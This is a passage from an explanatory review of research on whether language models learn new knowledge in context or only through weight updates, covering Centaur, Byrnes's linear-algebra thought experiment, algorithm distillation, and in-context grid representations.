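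The models' average error was 283 kilometres for cities more than 2,000 kilometres away, but they were less accurate for closer cities. Treutlein and colleagues think this is because the models had trouble writing distances shorter than any in their training. A model might therefore identify City 50337 as Paris and still give a poor answer for its distance from a nearby city.

Another task gave the models inputs and outputs of 19 unnamed functions, such as adding 14 or dividing by three and rounding down. Without any training on definitions, the models could often write a function's definition or compute its inverse. But they failed to learn some of the functions.

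Treutlein and colleagues also tried putting up to 200 of the training examples in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning it. This worked less well than fine-tuning on all five of their tasks, and it essentially failed for the unknown cities. Going from 10 to 200 examples brought little or no improvement.

However, the comparison gave fine-tuning an advantage. The researchers had chosen the tasks to demonstrate learning in the weights, and fine-tuning used thousands of relevant examples. They didn't let the models write out intermediate steps, which would probably help them work out a location from a list of distances. In preliminary tests, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 with examples in the prompt, and both models are now old.

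The connections supplied by pretraining can also be wrong. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that models generalise correctly from new facts and invent false ones for the same reason, which is that they tend to deduce implications by associating concepts. If the importer trained a model on facts about one supplier in Valencia who pays late, the model might predict that other suppliers there pay late too. This generalisation would be correct only if they do.

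### Centaur and experiments left out of its training

When a model predicts people, the correct response is whatever a person did, whereas the designers of the experiments above could specify it themselves. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) created Centaur by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychological experiments. Each prompt described an experiment in words and listed one person's choices in order. The training loss included only the model's predictions of those choices.

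Binz and colleagues scored the models by negative log-likelihood, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. Lower scores are better. For new participants in familiar experiments, Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models psychologists had designed for each experiment. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of about 64% for the actual choice, and 0.58 to about 56%.

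They then tested experiments that Psych-101 did not contain:

| Experiment | What Psych-101 lacked | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step task with magic carpets | This cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Maggie's farm | Repeated choices among exactly three options with uncertain rewards | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Questions based on a law school admission test | Any experiment on logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

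The magic-carpet experiment has the same structure as a Psych-101 experiment in which people choose spaceships to look for treasure on other planets, so the main change was the story. Psych-101 also contained tasks similar to Maggie's farm, but with two options or more than three. Centaur's success on both the magic-carpet experiment and Maggie's farm is good evidence that it can handle a modified condition when it has been trained on similar ones.

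Only the logic questions came from a new domain. Fine-tuning improved the score on them to 1.65, but that is not obviously good. If the questions had five options, as is normal in that admission test, giving each option a probability of 20% would score 1.61, which is slightly better. The improvement over Llama could then mostly mean that Centaur was less confident in wrong predictions, rather than that it had learned how people reason. Binz and colleagues also report good results on six more experiments outside the training set, including some on moral decisions and economic games.

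### Whether Centaur reads the instructions

Each prompt lists a person's earlier choices, so a model might predict the next choice from patterns in that list, such as a tendency to repeat the last choice. Xie and Zhu raised this possibility in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025).

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it fitted human choices best. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to output "J" every time. Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on two of the four tasks when only the choices were left, and on all four when only the instructions were removed or replaced. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions.

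Removing the instructions always made Centaur's predictions worse, as did the other changes, so Centaur made some use of the missing information. The order to output "J" is also a poor test of whether Centaur can predict people under a new rule, because Liu and Ding compared its predictions with choices people had made under the original instructions. The prompt also still listed those people's earlier choices. If it orders "J" every time but shows that a person pressed "I" in 25 of the last 50 rounds, the sensible prediction is that this person will keep ignoring the order. A model that always predicted "J" would follow the instruction but predict this person's choices poorly.

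Given the flag experiments, the criticism is still plausible. In Psych-101, the instructions always matched the recorded choices, so training did little to teach Centaur how to respond when the two conflict. A better test would change the instructions in a way that changes what people do, collect their choices under the new instructions, and have Centaur predict a choice from a prompt that contains no earlier ones.

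Binz and colleagues partly address the concern about copying. They let Centaur play through whole experiments using its own previous choices, so there were no human choices to copy. In a task with two options, it earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people. However, Psych-101 contained that task, so the result doesn't show that Centaur can do the same in a new one.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, examined the criticism in more detail with fourteen smaller models trained on Psych-101. Across 27 experiments, they kept the choices but replaced what people saw and the results they got with generic placeholders. This removed 75.7% of the information the models had learned to use and made their predictions worse than chance, so the models can't have relied on past choices alone. Some of the loss may have occurred because the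 placeholders made the prompts unlike anything in training, but a model that only copied habits from the list of choices should have lost much less.

Oh and Gobet's results for unseen experiments are less encouraging. On held-out participants from Psych-101, all fourteen fine-tuned models beat Qwen3-14B, the best model tested without fine-tuning. On 18 experiments from outside Psych-101, only three did. Many of the fourteen are much smaller than Qwen3-14B, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Size also mattered far more on the unseen experiments, where a tenfold increase in parameters improved the scores of fine-tuned Qwen3 models by 0.104, compared with 0.014 on Psych-101. Oh and Gobet therefore consider the predictions trustworthy for the kinds of experiment the models were trained on but unvalidated for other kinds.

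*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used Centaur to simulate 25 participants in each of 50 newly designed experiments. An AI system based on Gemini 3.1 Pro used the simulated choices to develop theories of how people decide. The paper tests such theories on ten experiments with human participants and reports that they can generalise to real people. The prompts kept the text format of Centaur's training data, which is a sensible precaution if fine-tuned behaviour can depend on incidental features of the prompt.

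A model may not need fine-tuning on human choices to predict them. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) used a system that retrieves relevant text and adds it to the prompt to give language models other than Centaur information about the structure of the two-step task. These models fitted human behaviour about as well as Centaur, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Da Pelo and colleagues argue from this that Centaur's accuracy is not evidence of human-like cognition. The result also suggests that a description in the prompt can replace a large amount of fine-tuning, at least for a task this well known, which the models may have read about in pretraining.

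## Whether a fixed network can build new concepts from its context

A description in the prompt could replace fine-tuning on the two-step task partly because the models had already learned the ideas involved. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2026 that this doesn't extend to a field whose concepts build on one another and never appeared in training. In his view, a language model can keep track of new information in its context, but it can use concepts fluently only if they are in its weights.

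### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes starts with systems that clearly acquire new knowledge, such as a deep Q network, a program that learns a video game by trial and error. It begins with random weights and estimates how much reward each move will bring. As it plays, a fixed rule keeps changing the weights to make the estimates more accurate. After millions of changes it can play well, even if it never saw an expert play.

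Suppose we record a million steps of this process and train a transformer to predict the deep Q network's next move. We then freeze the transformer's weights and let it choose the moves. Byrnes expects that the transformer won't keep improving over the next ten million moves, though the deep Q network might. To keep improving, the transformer would have to use only its activations (the temporary values it computes from the prompt) to reproduce what the deep Q network achieved by changing its weights.

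He grants that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could discover the learning algorithm in the recording and run it. But training a transformer can only find the best match among the functions a transformer can compute. More data can't help if the right hypothesis isn't among the candidates, just as it can't help with a task whose prior probability is zero.

A transformer's depth, or number of layers, is one limit on what it can compute. It produces each token in a forward pass, which sends information through the layers in order. Layer 7 can use what layer 6 computed for any earlier token, but layer 4 can't use what layer 7 computed. A network with 32 layers therefore performs at most 32 layers of computation in sequence per pass, even if a longer prompt gives it more to process in parallel.

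Learning a field takes many sequential steps if each concept depends on earlier ones. Byrnes accepts that a forward pass can imitate a few weight updates, such as the gradient-descent step that linear attention can compute. He therefore thinks future models might match what a group of brilliant people could do in a minute, but not what they could do in a century.

### A model that never saw linear algebra

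In his main thought experiment, a model's training text contains no linear algebra or anything that depends on it, but its prompt contains one or more linear algebra textbooks. He asks whether the model could answer difficult questions that the books don't answer directly, and develop the subject further.

Byrnes strongly predicts that the model could not. A typical sentence in such a book relates one unfamiliar concept to another. To understand eigenvectors, for example, the model first has to understand matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. It would have to work through this whole sequence in one forward pass, well enough to write a useful first token.

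A human student would also find the sentence meaningless at first. But she could study for weeks or months, and her brain would change as she did. When she came back to the sentence, she would already know what a matrix was and could concentrate on the new part.

Nobody has run this experiment. Byrnes supports his prediction by observing that developers spend heavily on training data, models struggle with unusual private codebases, and people doing very original work report that models fall back on familiar ideas. These observations fit his view but have other explanations. Better data also improves performance on familiar tasks, and a model can fail on a large codebase because it misses a few requirements in a long document, as models often did in *CL-bench*.

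Talkie's attempts at Python are the closest existing test, but talkie is too weak for us to conclude much from its failures. A 1930 cutoff wouldn't exclude linear algebra, since Arthur Cayley was working on matrices in the nineteenth century. Researchers would have to filter it out of a modern text collection, which would also remove much of statistics, physics and computer graphics. They'd need a second model trained without an equal amount of unrelated technical text, to check that the first hadn't just become worse at mathematics in general.

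### How written notes add steps

The main reply is that a language model doesn't have to do everything in one forward pass. It can write down an intermediate result, and the next pass can read that result in its first layer. If the network has $L$ layers and writes $T$ tokens, the longest possible sequence of computation has about

$$T \times L$$

layers. With 32 layers and 1,000 tokens, that is 32,000.

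In the textbook example, the model could work out what a matrix does and write an explanation in words it already understands. Later passes could start from that explanation instead of the original definition. The reply works even if current models are bad at this, as long as further training could make them good at it.

Byrnes answers that the weights don't change between passes, so each pass processes the notes as unfamiliar text, like an extra chapter of the textbook. If the network couldn't learn eigenvectors from any textbook in one forward pass, it couldn't learn them from any set of notes either. He compares this to a student who sends her finished notes back in time to herself before the course. Her earlier self would still need weeks to learn the subject.

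Suppose working out each new concept from the previous one takes 10 layers, and eigenvectors are the fourth concept in the sequence. Understanding them from scratch would take 40 layers, more than the network has. If the notes only repeat the four definitions, every later pass still needs all 40 layers, and Byrnes is right. But if the notes explain the fourth concept in terms the model already knew, a later pass might need only 10.

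The disagreement is therefore about whether such short explanations exist and whether a model could find them. Some parts of linear algebra do have them. We can describe a matrix as a table of numbers with a rule for turning one list of numbers into another. The rule is to multiply each row by the list, entry by entry, and add up the results. An eigenvector is a list, not all zeros, that the rule only multiplies by a single number. For the table with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the list (1, 1) becomes (3, 3), which is three times the original. A model that knows arithmetic could check this without having read any linear algebra.

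But using a concept in a new proof may take more than checking one example of it. A proof may need ten concepts at once, and a short explanation of each may leave out the connections between them. Byrnes also grants that a model with a long enough context could in principle imitate any computer program, one small step at a time, without understanding what the program does. The network's depth alone doesn't show whether training can produce a model that builds and uses new concepts efficiently.

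### Stored activations and trained notes

A second reply is that the values a transformer saves as it reads can affect its later output much as changed weights would. When it writes a new token, it doesn't process the whole textbook again. Each layer looks up the values it stored for earlier tokens in the key-value cache. A model could, for instance, store a detailed representation of "matrix" at the full stop that ends a good explanation, and look it up when it processes later tokens.

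The cache weakens the claim that the network starts afresh each time, because it keeps work from earlier passes available. But it doesn't add depth by itself. The values stored at layer 5 reflect only the first few layers of processing, and the richer results from layer 25 are available only to later layers. To use a deep result in an early layer, the model has to output it as tokens. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, far less information than the thousands of numbers that represent it inside the network can hold.

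The two replies therefore depend on each other. Written tokens bring results back to the early layers, and the cache stores what those layers compute from them. A third reply is that reinforcement learning could train models to do this well. A model might learn to write several explanations of a concept, identify which ones it can't use, and find analogies that suit its early layers. People developed mathematics slowly too, so the process could be very inefficient and still work.

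*Prosaic Continual Learning* sketches an untested training method. After finishing a task, a model writes short memories and longer documentation, and a new copy of the model then attempts the same task, similar tasks and unrelated ones. The reward depends on how well all the copies do, minus a penalty for long memories. This would favour notes that another copy can use, and would teach the model when to ignore them. The author expects notes to replace weight updates for most practical purposes, but thinks that real gains in intelligence would still come from training the next model.

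Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning can Perform Continual Learning Like Humans*, tested whether models retain several tasks that arrive one after another in the prompt. On sequences from simple random processes, some models, like people, remembered a task better when its practice examples were spread out, and best at a particular spacing. This is evidence that information can persist in a long context, but the paper didn't test whether a model can use one concept learned there to build another.

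### Imitating a learning algorithm

DeepMind researchers had already trained a transformer to imitate a learner. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms on many separate tasks and saved the complete histories, from the first clumsy attempts to near-optimal play. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from what came before it, by minimising

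$$-\sum_n \sum_t \log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\big)$$

where $a_t^{(n)}$ is the action at step $t$ of history $n$, $h_{t-1}^{(n)}$ is the history up to that point, and $o_t^{(n)}$ is what the learner currently observes. Nothing in this loss rewards the transformer for succeeding at a task. But because the original learners improved over time, predicting their actions well should require predicting the improvement too.

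After training, Laskin and colleagues froze the transformer's weights and gave it new tasks, with only its own recent actions and rewards in the prompt. The table compares it with a network that learned to adapt by interacting with the tasks directly, whose performance they used as a rough upper limit.

| Task | What the transformer had to find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | The best of ten options | Nearly as good as the algorithm it imitated |
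| Dark Room | An invisible goal in a room | Matched the comparison method |
| Dark Key-to-Door | An invisible key, then an invisible door | Matched the comparison method |
| Watermaze | A hidden platform, from images | Within 13% of the comparison method |

The transformer improved from one episode to the next and needed less experience than the algorithms it had imitated, although the algorithms eventually did slightly better. It needed a context of two to four episodes to perform near-optimally. A second transformer, trained only on expert play, mostly failed to explore or improve.

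The bandit result is the best evidence that the transformer learned a procedure. In training, the reward was under an odd-numbered option 95% of the time, while in the test it was under an even-numbered one equally often. A model that had only learned to prefer odd numbers would have done badly. However, even-numbered rewards were rare in training (with a density ratio of 19) rather than absent.

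### Whether the transformer learned how to learn

*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper* argues that the tasks were too similar and too simple to show that the transformer had learned a general learning algorithm. In the smaller version of Dark Room, the goal is in one of 81 positions, and a simple rule is enough to solve the task. If an earlier episode in the context reached the goal, the transformer can go back to where that episode found the reward. Otherwise, it can wander around.

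These tasks require very little information from the context. Choosing one position out of 81 takes about 6.3 bits. Key-to-Door has 81 × 81 = 6,561 combinations of key and door positions, or about 12.7 bits. Training covered fewer than 2,000 of them, but with 2,000 random histories, each position would have held the key and the door about 25 times each. Most test tasks therefore combined familiar key and door positions in new ways.

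The same rule could explain why the transformer trained on expert play did badly. Every episode in its training data ended in success, so the data contained no examples of looking elsewhere after a failure. Laskin and colleagues also started some runs with mediocre play in the prompt, and the first transformer improved on that play until its own was nearly optimal. The simple rule would also explain this improvement, because a single success reveals the goal.

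A transformer would provide better evidence if it was trained on rooms like these and then learned from its context to collect keys and unlock boxes. A more complicated task would also need more memory. If moves have random effects, a player may need many observations to estimate the odds, and a context that holds only a few episodes loses the early observations.

Byrnes also objects that a transformer trained on recordings of a learner could pick up how to play without picking up how the learner improves. Laskin and colleagues recorded the original algorithms until they had converged, so the transformer saw successful strategies during training. Learning faster than those algorithms therefore doesn't show that it could discover a strategy of its own.

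He suggests stopping the recordings well before the original learner has finished improving. If the transformer then improves beyond the best recorded play and finds strategies that no recording contained, it has learned something about how to improve. If it levels off near that best play, it has probably learned only strategies.

*Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, a later paper that Byrnes discusses, made training more varied by scrambling the inputs and actions of one task, and reported learning on different control tasks. A defender of the paper pointed to a graph in which the imitator beat its teacher, but later agreed that the imitator had probably trained on a longer recording than the graph showed, so the comparison didn't answer Byrnes's objection. The claimed transfer to different tasks would still be interesting if it held up.

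In an informal experiment, one of Byrnes's readers trained a small recurrent network to imitate a bandit algorithm for 50 steps and reported that it kept learning up to step 100. This is a small counterexample to the idea that an imitator must stop learning at its training horizon. But a good bandit algorithm only needs to count how often it has tried each option and average the rewards from each, which doesn't require building concepts on top of one another.

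### Asking for a higher score

Another way to get better behaviour from recorded data is to train a return-conditioned policy, a model that chooses actions given a desired return (the total reward it should collect). The user can then specify a high return. According to Laskin and colleagues, one such model learned to play many Atari games but couldn't improve by trial and error without further training.

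If the model learns the data perfectly, Bayes' rule gives its choice of action $a$ in state $s$ for a desired return $g$:

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \frac{p(a \mid s)\,p(g \mid s, a)}{p(g \mid s)}$$

If no recorded episode reached that return from that state, $p(g \mid s)$ is zero, so asking for a score higher than any in the data has the same problem as a weekend invoice when the data covers only weekdays.

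Conditioning a model on a supported return can still lead to bad choices. Suppose the tile importer trains a model on attempts to collect overdue payments of 1,000 euros. Offering a discount always brings in 600 euros, while sending a threatening letter has a 10% chance of bringing in the full 1,000 and otherwise brings in nothing. If the importer conditions the model on a return of 1,000 euros, the model will always choose the letter, because only letters ever brought in that much, even though they did so by luck. The importer will then collect 100 euros on average instead of 600.

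This problem disappears if the same action always has the same result, but the coverage problem remains. One recorded path might begin well and end badly, while another begins badly, passes through the same middle point, and ends well. A planner could join the two good halves. But the joined path's return may never have occurred in the data, so asking a return-conditioned model for it would push the model beyond the returns it was trained on.

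### Words that take on a new structure

These experiments judge models by their behaviour, but researchers can also look inside a network to see whether it represents something that only the prompt defines. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) assigned 16 unrelated common words to the squares of a hidden four-by-four grid. They generated a long list of words by taking a random walk between neighbouring squares, and had Llama-3.1-8B predict the next word.

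As the list grew, the model named words from neighbouring squares more often, and its internal representations changed too. Park and colleagues averaged the activations for each word and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. The plotted points gradually formed the shape of the grid. When the words already had an order of their own, such as the days of the week, the new structure was still present but didn't dominate the old one.

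*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. An induction circuit finds earlier occurrences of the current word and makes the words that followed them more likely. If "river" and "coat" have each followed "lamp" earlier in the context, the model can predict a valid neighbour of "lamp" by copying, without representing the grid. Ransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, replicated the main result and examined whether the model uses the grid shape or produces it as a side effect.

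Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, conclude that the model both copies transitions and infers structure. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring of 16 words. When both kinds of walk used the same words in equal proportions, the grid and the ring appeared along separate directions in the model's activations. The researchers argue that copying alone would have produced a single blend.

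They then took the activations from a prompt about the grid and inserted them at the end of a prompt about the ring. In late layers, this almost completely transferred the preference for grid neighbours. The model even favoured pairs of words that never occurred together in the ring prompt. Adding the average difference between grid and ring activations recovered about 45% of the preference, while adding random directions had almost no effect.

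This is good evidence that the late activations influence the answer, but weaker evidence that the model inferred a grid. The inserted activations came from a prompt in which the grid pairs could have occurred many times, so they may encode neighbours copied from earlier in that prompt. Kowalyshyn and colleagues say that a lower value of their distance measure means a closer match to the structure, yet the value was higher in their longest prompts (0.828) than in short ones (0.785). The difference is within the stated margin of 0.076, so it is weak evidence either way.

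*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) made copying harder by assigning four words to each square of a hidden four-by-four grid and printing one of them at random whenever the walk visited that square. The model still gave higher scores to words from neighbouring squares. Copying could explain part of this, because a 2,048-word prompt would contain about 93% of the 768 possible ordered pairs of neighbouring words. But the paper also reports a clear separation for zero-shot predictions, which suggests that the model inferred something about the hidden squares.

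### Whether models can use the new structure

A model can represent a structure without being able to use it for anything else. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested this with four open-weight models of 4 to 27 billion parameters. The models usually predicted a valid next word when they continued the list immediately. They did much worse when the list was in the user's message and the prediction came a few tokens later, in the model's reply, although their representations of the grid were about equally good in both cases.

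In a second test, the prompt contained the walk, followed by examples of a rule such as "move two squares down", with each square identified only by its word. The best results from open-weight models were around 40%, on the smaller grid. Longer walks didn't help. The words' representations matched the grid less well in the examples than during the walk. Lepori and colleagues call the representations largely "inert", meaning the model doesn't use them in the new task.

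Results improved greatly when the prompt stated the coordinates of every word. Some open-weight models then exceeded 75%, so difficulty learning the rule couldn't explain all of the failures.

Lepori and colleagues also tested four reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some did fairly well when the words were arranged in a line, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when the prompt listed the coordinates. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse without its written reasoning, while the smaller Gemini model sometimes did better.

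These results give some support to both sides of the argument about Byrnes's thought experiment. The open-weight results fit the idea that a structure worked out in late layers is of little use to later passes. Lepori and colleagues suggest making such information available to earlier layers as a possible remedy. But the list of coordinates is the kind of note Byrnes's critics have in mind, because it made the structure usable without changing the weights, though the models did not reliably write such a list themselves.

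A grid isn't a new concept for these models, so even perfect scores would only have shown that they could assign new words to a familiar structure. The failures therefore can't be due to the concept being new. They suggest that models of 2025 had a separate difficulty with turning evidence into usable notes, though newer ones may be better at it.

### Mathematical results from 2026

Research mathematics might be a more direct test, because nobody can have trained a model on a proof that didn't exist. In a run by Epoch AI with a fixed budget, AI solved two of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The 66 failures are weak evidence that AI can't build new concepts, since human mathematicians hadn't solved those problems either, and AI might have solved more with a larger budget.

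OpenAI released a much larger collection in October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It contains 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors, so we can't count all 722 as established theorems. Even for a checked proof, somebody has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the manuscript's claim.

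If most of the results hold up, they are strong evidence that models can carry out long arguments whose later steps depend on earlier ones. That would count against any version of Byrnes's argument in which the depth of a forward pass limits the length of useful reasoning. But his thought experiment concerns concepts missing from the weights, and this model presumably learned much existing mathematics in training. A theorem can be new even if its proof only combines known definitions and methods. Earlier in 2026, Byrnes wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had not produced useful new conceptual frameworks.

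To find out whether a proof contains a new concept, mathematicians would have to do more than check that it is correct. They would have to look for definitions that the model introduced itself and that several later results relied on. Researchers with access to the model could then give one of these definitions to a fresh copy, along with an unrelated problem where it might be useful. If the copy could solve the problem with the definition but not without it, that would be evidence that a model with fixed weights can build on a concept that it first wrote as text.
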